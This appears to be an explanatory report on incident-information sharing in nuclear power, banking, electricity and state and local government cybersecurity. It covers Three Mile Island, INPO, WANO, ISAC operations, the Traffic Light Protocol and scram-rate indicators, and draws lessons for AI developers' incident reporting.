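# How critical industries share incident information, and what AI companies can learn from them

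## What are these bodies and why were they set up?

In several industries, competing companies run joint bodies to tell one another about attacks, breakdowns and near misses. Banks, power companies and hospitals in the United States do this mainly through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which each collect and distribute threat information for one sector. Nuclear plant operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) worldwide. INPO, the oldest of these bodies, dates from 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A very similar incident had happened at another plant eighteen months before the accident.

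### From Davis-Besse to Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. It should have released excess pressure and then closed, but cooling water kept escaping. The pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps meant to replace what was lost. The consequences were minor. The plant was running at only 9 percent power, and the crew shut a backup valve about 20 minutes after the failure. These details come from the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny.

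Several people saw how much worse it could have been. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactors at both plants, warned in an internal memorandum that the same mistake at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the reactor core and damaged the fuel. He said operators needed clear instructions. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed to the same likely error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed how the water level could rise while pressure fell and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had both investigated Davis-Besse, but neither told other utilities what their operators should do.

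At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, which was running at 97 percent power. The relief valve opened, as designed, and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close had been sent. The company had installed that light after the valve stuck open a year earlier. About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising, partly because the cooling water was heating up and expanding, and it kept rising. The operators had been trained never to let the system fill completely, so within a few minutes they shut off one pump and throttled the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam bubbles began to form in the reactor only after that.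 The bubbles pushed more water into the pressurizer, and the operators again took the high level to mean that the system had plenty of water.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Too little radiation escaped to have a detectable effect on physical health, but the commission estimated that the accident cost $1 billion or more.

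Even a bulletin to every plant after Davis-Besse might not have been enough. At Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran Three Mile Island, reports from other plants went first to technical analysts with no nuclear background. The reports could take months to reach the training department, where they often waited months more, and the department held only one two-hour class a year on events elsewhere. The NRC collected a lot of information about operating plants but had no systematic way to search it for danger signs. The commission said the system lacked "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but nobody then took the answers to the staff who needed them. Poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room also contributed to the accident, but the commission judged that Babcock & Wilcox could have prevented it by heeding its engineer's warning.

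In its report of 30 October 1979, the Kemeny Commission called on the industry to systematically gather, review and analyse operating experience from all nuclear plants, and to build an international network to send the results quickly to the companies affected. It suggested that the "recently created" INPO could take on a related task, setting safety standards and evaluating plants against them. It separately recommended that the regulator look for patterns in abnormal events and penalise companies that failed to report new safety information.

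### Who founded them, who pays and who joins

The utilities were planning INPO before the commission reported. On 5 September 1979 Loftness (1979), the Washington director of the Electric Power Research Institute, sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on establishing INPO. The new institute already had a steering committee, under Bill Lee of Duke Power. A later account, *our history*, dates the formal founding to December 1979 and describes it as a response to the commission's recommendations. The September letter suggests a looser connection, in which the commission's report added weight to a plan the industry already had.

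According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO is a non-profit corporation that issues no capital stock, so nobody owns it in the ordinary sense. Its money comes mainly from members' dues, which depend on how many plant sites and reactors each member has. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million. INPO's chief executive sits on the board with chief executives of member companies, so the companies INPO scrutinizes also direct it. INPO's founders accepted this arrangement because they believed any one nuclear company's conduct affects all the others.

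Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. There were 22 such members at the start of 2025, according to the part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026) that INPO wrote. Many part-owners of plants are associate members, and several large suppliers take part voluntarily. No law requires membership, and some newcomers are hesitating. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later.

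WANO was set up in response to a larger disaster, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. According to WANO, Chernobyl ended the belief that operators could work solely within their own companies or countries. Operators from 31 countries met in Moscow on 15 May 1989 to sign its charter. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989), they wanted to exchange information on reactor design and operation faster, create a common database, put the staffs of different plants in direct contact and improve the industry's public image. WANO now has more than 125 members, who operate more than 460 reactors.

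Like INPO, WANO belongs and answers to its members. WANO's *governance and structure* describes a general assembly and a governing board, on which the four regional centres (Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo) have three seats each. Members pay annual fees to the London office, according to WANO's *who are our members*, and companies building their first plant can join before they have a reactor. INPO runs the Atlanta centre and represents the American utilities. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporozhie plant, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that WANO is neither a regulator nor a lobby and has no direct link to governments. Both INPO and WANO send teams of experienced staff to inspect their members' plants.

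The ISACs began with Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Clinton signed on 22 May 1998 to protect critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, banking and telecommunications on which much else depends. Private companies owned most of that infrastructure and saw most of the attacks on it, so the government asked each sector to set up its own organisation for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The first centres appeared in 1999. More than twenty now belong to the National Council of ISACs, covering sectors that include finance, electricity, health, shipping and space. Japan, India and the European energy industry have their own centres.

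ISACs differ in ownership and funding. The financial services centre is a non-profit funded by membership fees from banks, insurers and other firms. The electricity centre is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which also writes reliability standards for the grid. Some other centres have relied on public money. Companies generally join by choice. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, but many of the thousands of organisations in a sector such as finance or health never join their ISAC.

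### Sharing, reporting and response

A company that finds something wrong can tell its peers, notify an authority or start fixing the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates these activities, which people often group together as incident reporting. The same distinctions apply to the older industries. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit through which several developers of the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have shared safety and security information under a March 2025 agreement.

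| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, usually before harm occurs | After a defined event, within a set period | During the event and the recovery |
| Direction | Between all participants | From the company to an authority | Varies with the event |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
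| Recipients | Other companies, researchers, sometimes government | A regulator or other designated body | The company's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |

Three Mile Island shows why the differences matter. A warning from Babcock & Wilcox to its customers after Davis-Besse would have been information sharing. The event reports that Metropolitan Edison owed the NRC were incident reporting, and the Kemeny Commission found repeated omissions in them. The operators' struggle with the valve and the pumps was incident response. Better reports alone would not have helped the operators, because the NRC had no reliable way to turn them into warnings for other plants.

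The Frontier Model Forum argues that a law on incident reporting should define narrowly which events companies must report. It says that broad definitions would make serious cases harder to find among trivial ones, and that voluntary channels are generally better suited to less serious events and early warning signs. It also argues that taking part in a sharing forum should not expose a company to reporting duties, because companies would then share less. The reasoning is plausible, but its members are the companies that such laws would bind, so they have an interest in keeping the laws narrow.

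Nuclear practice is less clear-cut than the FMF's scheme. When INPO finds something that a plant must report to the NRC, it tells the company's managers so that they can report it themselves. If they do not, INPO takes responsibility for making sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules, as INPO explains in its section of the national report issued under the NRC's name. The NRC also uses operating data that INPO collects, so plants do not have to supply the same figures twice. A sharing body can evidently have some ties to the regulator and still keep its members. However, American nuclear companies have lived with close regulation for decades, and a younger industry might react differently.

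### What the members tell one another

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 1977, for example, a valve failed and the operators misread the signs, but the reactor was at such low power that nothing serious followed. Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. They are also easy to ignore, since nobody is forced to act when there is no damage.

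A threat indicator is a technical sign of an attack. If a bank finds one of its computers sending data to an internet address that criminals control, that address is a threat indicator, and other banks can search their records for it and block it. A malicious file's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the file wherever it turns up, serves the same purpose.

The nuclear industry uses the term "operating experience" for lessons from events at a company's own plants and at other companies' plants. Before the Three Mile Island accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. A record of those failures, with an explanation of how a stuck valve drains the cooling system and misleads the operators, would have been very useful operating experience. According to the Kemeny Commission, Babcock & Wilcox neither told its customers about the failures nor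 stressed them in its own training courses.

ISACs mostly share information about outside attackers, whereas the nuclear bodies mostly examine their members' own mistakes. WANO tells prospective members that sharing lets plants learn from each other's errors and avoid repeating them. Companies risk more by disclosing their own mistakes. A nuclear operator that describes how its staff misread an instrument is admitting to a fault in its training or management, while a bank that circulates a hostile internet address reveals little about itself, except perhaps that somebody attacked it.

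These bodies' work also depends on whether they deal with attacks or accidents. Attackers can change the internet addresses they use within hours, so warnings about those addresses have to be shared quickly, and software can do much of the sharing and blocking. Finding out why a trained crew misunderstood its instruments takes experienced people and sometimes months, but the lesson can stay useful for as long as similar plants are running.

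These bodies' roles overlap somewhat. ISACs also share information about weaknesses in software that their members use, and INPO has recently issued a standard on resilience to external threats such as extreme weather. AI developers have reason to share both kinds of information, because outsiders attack their models and the models themselves can have dangerous flaws.

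## How does an information sharing and analysis centre work?

ISACs collect reports from their members, check them and turn them into warnings that other members can act on. FS-ISAC, the centre for banks and other financial firms, publishes its working rules, so a phishing attack on a bank is a good example of this process.

### One phishing campaign, from the first bank to the others

Suppose employees of a bank receive emails that seem to come from a payroll company. A link leads to a fake login page that collects passwords, and an attachment installs malicious software. One employee reports the email, and the bank's security team finds several more. The team records the threat indicators (the sender's address, the address of the fake page and the attachment's fingerprint) and blocks them on the bank's network. Other banks may never hear of the attack, because FS-ISAC's members choose what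 to submit, and a busy security team may move on to the next problem without submitting anything.

Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in effect since 2022, the bank can enter the details in an application called Share, post them in the members' chat or email them to FS-ISAC's analysts. Software processes Share submissions, but analysts have to process chat posts and emails by hand before an alert goes out, which delays the warning.

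FS-ISAC leaves the bank's name off the alert unless the bank explicitly agrees to appear. This spares the bank embarrassment, but other members cannot judge how reliable the source is or call its security team with questions. Anonymity may also reduce sharing overall, though the evidence here is one insider's recollection. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC, told a conference that in FS-ISAC's early days banks were reluctant to put their names to information, which discouraged others from sharing. When members "actually saw who was sharing, they shared more" (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

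The software confirms who sent the submission, extracts the indicators and compares them with commercial databases and earlier reports. It then gives each indicator a confidence score and publishes an automated alert. According to FS-ISAC's *FAQs*, no human analyses these alerts before they go out, and each one carries a label warning readers of this. Members get the information quickly, but mistakes can get through. If the bank had accidentally listed the real payroll company's web address, other banks could block their own payroll provider.

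Analysts then study the same material. They might connect the fake page to a known criminal group, or notice that other banks have reported similar emails. FS-ISAC says its alerts describe a threat, give its severity and recommend solutions. This work takes longer. The attackers may have abandoned some of the addresses by the time the analysts finish, but the description of their methods stays useful for longer.

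Some members will still miss the warning. FS-ISAC sends alerts to groups based on membership tier, region and interests, and users can filter out more. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only notices critical to the whole sector, and those that do would probably never see an alert about an ordinary phishing campaign. Members that want indicators sent straight to their security software have to request a separate account, and some tiers pay extra for it. Members without one have to copy the addresses from the alert by hand.

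At a bank with an automated feed, email filters and firewalls can block the fake page soon after the indicators arrive. Staff can also search old records to see whether anyone has already visited the page. A cautious bank may check new indicators before blocking anything, which avoids cutting off legitimate sites but gives the attackers more time. Attackers can also get around the blocks by registering a new web address or altering the attachment, since even a tiny change gives the file a different fingerprint.

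### Who may see what: the Traffic Light Protocol

The bank also has to decide how widely recipients may share its information, which it indicates with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. Version 2.0 has been in force since August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the material | What the bank might mark this way |
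|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Which of its accounts the attackers entered |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A weakness in its login system that it has not yet fixed |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know | The addresses and file fingerprints to block |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as its sector, but not through public channels | A description of how the attackers work |
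| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to the public on recognising the emails |

FIRST counts four labels because it treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, version 2.0 added that variant and renamed the WHITE label CLEAR.

FS-ISAC's rules still use WHITE, and their definition of AMBER is narrower than the standard one. Members may share AMBER material with staff who need it and with service providers bound by contract to keep it confidential, but the rules do not provide for sharing it with clients. The same label can therefore permit different things at different centres.

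FS-ISAC treats any information that arrives without a label as AMBER. This protects a bank that forgets to choose a label, but it also keeps useful warnings from people outside the membership. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage* requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing more widely than a label allows, which takes time. The labels cannot stop anyone from forwarding an email, so they depend on trust and on membership contracts, which at FS-ISAC bind companies even after they leave.

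### STIX, TAXII and the government's feed

Security programs from different suppliers can exchange indicators only if they use the same format. The usual one is Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX), which a note on JD Supra compares to a standard form for describing a threat. An entry for the phishing campaign would contain the fake page's address and the date from which the indicator applied. It could also link to entries on the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploit and possible defences. People can read STIX files, but they are mainly meant to let software act on an indicator without anyone retyping it.

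A companion standard, Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII), specifies how the files are sent. The ISAC runs a TAXII server, and each member runs a program that connects to it and downloads new entries. FS-ISAC and the electricity centre, E-ISAC, both offer such feeds.

Neither standard improves the information itself. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, the state and local government centre, reviewed its sources in 2024. It removed or restricted several, some of them federal, because they supplied old material or repeated other sources. CIS's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* reports that the federal sources had provided over 35 percent of incoming data, but on average less than 2 percent of that was both unique and shareable. CIS reports far fewer false alarms since making these changes.

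The US government's own feed, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), uses the same two standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs it and charges nothing. To submit through the feed, however, a company needs TAXII software, a digital certificate costing about $200 and a signed agreement on securing the connection, according to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021). CISA acknowledges that many smaller businesses cannot meet these requirements. They can use a web form or email instead, or go through an ISAC.

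CISA passes most submissions on in real time but holds some back so that staff can remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It also adds a score showing how far other sources support each indicator. Cyware's *Automated Indicator Sharing with CTIX* explains that CISA hides the submitter's identity by default, though a company can choose to reveal it to federal bodies only or to every participant. Each anonymous submitter keeps the same pseudonym, so recipients can follow its reports over time and judge their quality. FS-ISAC's alerts, as its rules describe them, have no equivalent to these pseudonyms.

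The labels affect who receives the bank's warning through AIS. CISA sends GREEN and CLEAR material from companies to all participants, but AMBER material only to federal agencies. FS-ISAC passes nothing to the government without the originator's permission. If the bank gives permission but leaves its submission at the default AMBER, federal agencies receive the indicators and other companies on the feed do not. Participants may take information from AIS without contributing any, and federal auditors have reported falling participation. The 2015 Act gives companies legal protection for sharing in this way. In November 2026, infrastructure operators' associations were asking Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

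### Calls, chat groups and exercises

A bank can use an automated feed to find out which addresses to block. The feed is much less help when the bank needs to decide whether to take its online services down, or wants to know how another bank restored its systems, so members discuss these questions with each other.

When a serious incident begins, FS-ISAC opens a chat channel to all members on AMBER terms, where they exchange indicators, defences and news. It may also open RED channels for the firms directly hit, according to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*. Those firms can discuss details there that they would not put in an alert. FS-ISAC also holds calls about current threats twice a month in each of its three world regions and can arrange others at short notice. Chat has fewer restrictions than Share. Members can discuss public news or ask for product advice in chat, but a news story counts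 as a formal submission only if they can connect it to something that happened at their own firm.

Personal contacts can also lead to practical help. In 2012 Iran-linked hackers tried to knock the websites of large American banks offline and accidentally hit a small Midwestern bank with the same name as one of their targets. Other FS-ISAC members sent staff to help it restart, Anderson recalled.

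Exercises let companies practise for an emergency. E-ISAC and its parent body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), organise GridEx, in which electricity companies and officials work through simulated attacks on the grid. According to HSToday, NERC uses participants' comments to recommend improvements. If a company discovers during an exercise that nobody knows whom to call, it can fix the problem without having to admit to a real failure.

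### Four centres compared

FS-ISAC has about 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *What we do*. Regulators cannot use its member channels, although it admits regulators' staff who need the information to protect their own systems. FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC are private non-profits, while MS-ISAC and E-ISAC have had much closer ties to public bodies.

| Centre | Members | Main funding | Relation to government |
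|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Banks, insurers, credit unions, payment companies and others | Dues, by tier | Private, with liaison staff at CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre |
| Health-ISAC | Hospitals, health insurers, makers of drugs and medical devices | Dues | Private |
| MS-ISAC | State, local, tribal and territorial bodies | Dues, with some subsidy from CIS; largely federal money until 2025 | Private operator serving public bodies |
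| E-ISAC | North American electricity companies | NERC, plus fees for some services | Part of NERC, which a federal regulator oversees |

E-ISAC also covers physical threats such as gunfire, drones and theft of equipment. Its *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies submit records of physical incidents every week or month and receive an analysis of how they compare with others. The analysis gives them a direct reason to contribute, which they would not have if they only received a feed. Energy companies can also pay to join a programme with the Department of Energy that places monitoring devices on their networks, so analysts can look for attackers without waiting for the company to notice and report them.

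### Keeping E-ISAC apart from the enforcers

NERC writes and enforces the grid's reliability standards. A company that tells E-ISAC about a break-in may also reveal that it violated one of those standards, so NERC has tried to keep what E-ISAC learns away from its enforcement staff.

NERC's code of conduct forbids E-ISAC staff to pass on information about possible violations and forbids compliance staff to seek it from them. The two groups work separately and use separate networks. The security consultant Tom Alrich told Utility Dive that NERC had built a wall through its Washington office to divide them. Before E-ISAC circulates a report, it removes details that identify a member, unless the member agrees to include them.

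Many companies remain wary. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a group that continues the work of a former congressional commission, found that utilities' lawyers sometimes advised them to withhold information from E-ISAC for fear of liability. NERC told Utility Dive that the separation had worked "without fail", and Alrich also thinks the worry is exaggerated. However, a utility's lawyer cannot easily check what happens inside NERC, and risks little by advising the utility not to share.

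The commission found no obvious solution. E-ISAC would probably lose important funding and relationships if it moved out of NERC. Ron Fabela, an executive at a cybersecurity firm, suggested that CISA could run it, but warned that federal agencies lag behind private companies in this work.

In the nuclear industry, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of a breach that a company does not report, whereas E-ISAC staff are not allowed to tell NERC's enforcement staff about a possible violation. A company that shares information with E-ISAC must still separately make any reports that the law or NERC's standards require.

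### MS-ISAC after the federal money ended

According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), MS-ISAC began receiving federal money in 2005 and for years gave state and local governments free membership. In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. CIS spent roughly $1 million a month to keep the services going. The National Association of Counties, whose members include many of the governments affected, reports in *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) that the remaining federal money ended in September 2025, when CISA's agreement with CIS expired.

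MS-ISAC now charges for membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would raise its lowest annual fee, for bodies with budgets under $25 million, from $995 to $1,495. The centre had 18,574 members on the day its federal funding ended, including all 56 states and territories. Eight months later it had 5,618, a fall of about 70 percent, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Only 21 states remained. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky decided membership was not worth the cost.

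Some states have paid for all their local governments to belong. Eleven had done so by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and NACo put the number at sixteen in November. CIS also offers free or cheaper membership to some of the smallest governments, but in mid-2026 only 254 of the 1,592 members in the lowest budget tier were receiving it.

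The supply of data has fallen much less than the membership. MS-ISAC still collects information from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 intrusion sensors on government networks, only slightly fewer than before. Many of the members that left may have contributed little, and CIS began by removing non-paying bodies that used few of its services. CIS considers the overall effect on its intelligence minimal and in some respects positive, although it concedes that staff cuts did some harm at first. But CIS now depends on selling memberships, which gives it an incentive to judge the effect favourably, and its assessment covers only the information that members still receive.

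Governments that left MS-ISAC can still read some of its work, but later than members do. According to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, the centre publishes finished reports about two weeks after members get them, and advisories usually within 72 hours. Its free indicator feed contains material from public sources or from attacks that its members no longer see. In the phishing example, a town outside the centre might get the fake page's address only after the attackers had stopped using it. Governments that leave may also find cyber insurance harder to afford, because insurers consider ISAC membership. The membership figures don't show whether more attacks have succeeded.

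In June 2026, GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* reported that Senator Mark Warner had proposed a bill to fund the centre again. State and local governments can now use federal cybersecurity grants to pay for membership, according to CIS's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Direct federal funding had not returned by November.

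### How ISACs use AI

ISACs have good reasons to automate. MS-ISAC has had fewer staff since the cuts and has automated more of its routine work. New members, for example, now take a self-guided tour of its website instead of attending a welcome session led by staff. At the RSAC security conference in 2026, Anderson said Health-ISAC was exploring whether AI could send out alerts faster and gather public information for its daily reports. The National Council of ISACs, which she also chairs, was considering a working group on responsible use of AI across sectors. These efforts are separate from plans for an AI-ISAC, a new centre that would share information about threats to AI.

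In September, CIS began a trial with OpenAI in which state and local bodies use the company's technology to find weaknesses in their systems and decide which to fix first. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot*, the trial is meant to test whether AI helps these bodies make better decisions and respond faster. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees.

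The ISAC leaders at the conference all accepted that automation could lower the quality of what they send out. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC was the most sceptical, and had seen no AI product on the market "that people trust". She feared that faster output would become noise and that members would stop trusting their ISACs. She also worried that once AI had analysed a report, members could no longer trace who had handled the information and whether anyone had changed it.

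FS-ISAC already sends alerts that no person has analysed, but it labels them and scores the indicators. An AI-written summary is harder to check because it can combine several anonymous reports and add conclusions that none of the contributors reached. An analyst checking it would need to go back to the original submissions, and perhaps only the ISAC's staff can connect those to the companies that sent them.

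## How do nuclear operators share lessons from incidents?

Nuclear operators share lessons much more slowly than banks share threat indicators, but they have to do more with what they receive. An American nuclear plant may have 90 days to file its full report on an event. If INPO or WANO then issues formal recommendations, every member plant must act on them, and visiting reviewers check whether it has.

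### From one plant to the others

Suppose a backup diesel generator at a nuclear plant fails to start during a routine test. The failure harms nobody that day, but it could be very serious in a blackout, because these generators run cooling pumps and other safety equipment if the grid fails. Staff repair the generator and look for the cause. If they trace the failure to a badly made replacement part, they also need to find out whether the plant's other generators contain the same part, and why nobody noticed the defect when the part was delivered.

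No plant can investigate every problem this thoroughly. The more problems staff report, the more a plant needs thresholds for deciding which ones need further work, according to guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safety and safeguards. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* explains that international standards also require operators to obtain and evaluate information on events at other plants.

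American plants report events to INPO through a shared database. INPO's section of the NRC's national report describes three deadlines, depending on the event's priority. For the most urgent events, the plant has six business days from discovery to enter a tentative record. For the next group it has 30 days, or until ten days after the end of the month in which it discovered the event. For the rest it has 90 days to submit a finished record. Other plants can read the tentative records during the investigation, so they get an early warning, but it may include a first guess that turns out to be wrong.

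INPO's analysts screen each report, tag it and judge how significant it is. They also look for trends in event reports, equipment failures, performance figures and reports to regulators. One generator failure may be bad luck, but several involving the same part suggest a defect that other plants have and don't know about. About a third of INPO's technical staff are on loan or liaison from the industry, so some have recently worked at a plant.

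INPO and WANO then choose how to tell everyone else. INPO has four levels of event report. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes four kinds of WANO document, of which the SOER is the most demanding.

| Document | Contents | What plants do with it |
|---|---|---|
| INPO Level 1 | Recommendations after significant events, a critical issue or a worsening trend | Must comply |
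| INPO Level 2 | Recommendations on a concern that affects many plants, even if no single event was significant | Must comply |
| INPO Level 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| INPO Level 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act where appropriate |
| WANO SOER | Main causes of significant events or trends, with recommendations | Must implement the recommendations |
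| WANO Significant Event Report | Detailed analysis of significant events | Review the lessons and act where they apply |
| WANO Just-in-Time report | Past events and questions relevant to a particular task | Use it to brief a crew before the job |
| WANO Hot Topic | Short summary of a trend or event, with tools such as assessment guides | Use it as needed |

WANO says members are "expected" to implement SOER recommendations. In EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017), Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, called implementation mandatory.

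Each SOER comes with a summary and training material, according to Dixon's *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris*. On the morning a crew is due to replace a generator part, they can use a Just-in-Time report to discuss how the same job went wrong elsewhere.

### Two cases from INPO

WANO publishes SOERs only on its members' website, so outsiders can see little of how each one came about. INPO has publicly outlined two comparable cases, but the resulting reports are also for members only.

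One case concerned leaking fuel rods, the long metal tubes that hold a reactor's uranium. Small pieces of debris carried by the cooling water can wear a hole in them. In 2017 and 2018 INPO sent teams to plants with recent fuel failures. Each team, made up of one INPO fuel specialist and two people from other companies, recorded what had caused the failures and what the plant was doing about them. In mid-2018 INPO sent the whole industry a trend report on the main causes and ways to correct them. In 2019 it issued a Level 2 report that set a new standard for eliminating failures caused by debris, and compliance became mandatory.

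A binding standard came about two years after the first visits. INPO and the fuel suppliers then visited two fuel factories in 2024, with a third visit planned for 2025. INPO has not said publicly how many failures prompted the standard or how many have occurred since, so outsiders cannot judge how well it worked.

INPO moved faster when the problem was operator performance. In autumn 2016 it noticed a rise in events involving basic operating skills, and in 2017 it issued a Level 1 report, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*. During 2017 and 2018 its teams also made more than 20 visits to the plants contributing to the trend, where they watched operators in training and at work. INPO credits the visits and the report with a lasting improvement. That may well be right, but such a rise sometimes reverses without intervention, and INPO gives no figures that would help separate the two effects.

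### Checking that plants have acted

INPO and WANO run peer reviews, in which experienced staff from other operators inspect a plant and check, among other things, whether it has put past lessons into practice. Alexey Kovynev, who took part in one, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that checking the status of SOER recommendations is an important part of each review. Reviewers read documents, interview staff, tour the plant and watch people work.

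With the diesel generator, a plant might show reviewers a procedure requiring staff to inspect new parts. The reviewers could then ask the storekeeper how the inspection works, or look at parts already on the shelf. WANO asks its teams to judge how effective the plant's actions have been, which is a more demanding test than checking whether the plant has filed a reply. WANO also checks new reactors before their operators first load fuel.

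The main weakness is delay, because WANO reviews each plant about every four years. A plant that receives a new recommendation just after its review could wait almost four years for the next full one. American plants have visits roughly every two years, and INPO follows their performance in between.

### Who reports too little

These arrangements depend on plants reporting events. All WANO members must report events that meet its criteria, but Prozesky told EPRI Journal that WANO still occasionally found "silent" units, meaning reactors that reported nothing for a year. He did not say how many there were or which companies ran them. WANO treats silence as a possible sign of a poor reporting culture and works with the plant to improve it. A silent reactor could have had an uneventful year, but WANO's approach seems sensible because the criteria are meant to catch minor events as well as serious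 ones.

Information from suppliers is another gap. In 2017 WANO had no reactor vendors as members, so it could only encourage plant owners to get more information from vendors about problems during construction and commissioning. In the diesel example, the manufacturer might hear about the same defect from five customers before any of them heard about it from each other. Babcock & Wilcox was in a similar position before Three Mile Island.

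Some lessons also aren't shared across national borders. Prozesky estimated in World Nuclear News' 2017 article *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that WANO picked up 95 percent of the reports on American events that INPO's international participants could see. INPO's policy is still to give WANO all its event reports, but INPO says increasingly complex US export controls have limited this sharing in recent years.

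### Scrams and other shared indicators

Besides event reports, which explain why things went wrong, operators share performance indicators to see whether things are going wrong more often. Each plant calculates these indicators in the same way. American plants send INPO operating data every month and can compare their results with everyone else's. The indicators include workers' total radiation dose, the rate of industrial accidents and the capability factor, which is roughly the share of its maximum output that a plant was able to supply.

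One of the best-known indicators is the number of scrams. A scram is a sudden reactor shutdown in which control rods enter the core and stop the nuclear chain reaction within seconds. Instruments trigger it automatically when a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a set limit, and operators can also trigger it by hand. A scram protects the reactor, but frequent scrams suggest recurring equipment faults or human errors.

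A raw count would be unfair to reactors that run for more of the year, so the indicator adjusts for running time. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) gives the formula in its data sheet *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*:

**Scram rate = unplanned automatic scrams × 7,000 ÷ hours critical**

A reactor is "critical" when its chain reaction is sustaining itself, so the hours critical are essentially the hours it was running. A reactor with 2 scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000 = 1.75. A reactor with 1 scram in 4,000 hours has the same rate, because it had half as many scrams in half the time. The CNSC's 2024 version of the sheet uses totals for the last four quarters and treats 7,000 hours as a full year, which corresponds to a reactor running for about 80 percent of the 8,760 hours in a calendar year.

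The scram rate is a poor guide to any single reactor over a short period. For a reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year, each scram adds 0.875, so one faulty relay can double its score from 0.875 to 1.75. Averages across many reactors are steadier. Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* reported the median across plants for nearly all the indicators but used the mean for scrams, probably because many reactors have no scrams in a given year, so the median could be zero even when other reactors are doing badly.

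The formula also leaves out scrams that operators trigger by hand, so nobody has to worry about the plant's score before pressing the button. But the indicator then misses cases where a crew sees a pump failing and shuts the reactor down just before the automatic system would have, even though the problem is nearly the same. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, in *The Thresholds of Performance Indicator*, counts both kinds and sorts the results into four bands, with boundaries at 3, 6 and 25. If the reactor with 2 automatic scrams in 8,000 hours also had 2 manual ones, its rate on this measure would be 3.5, outside the best band.

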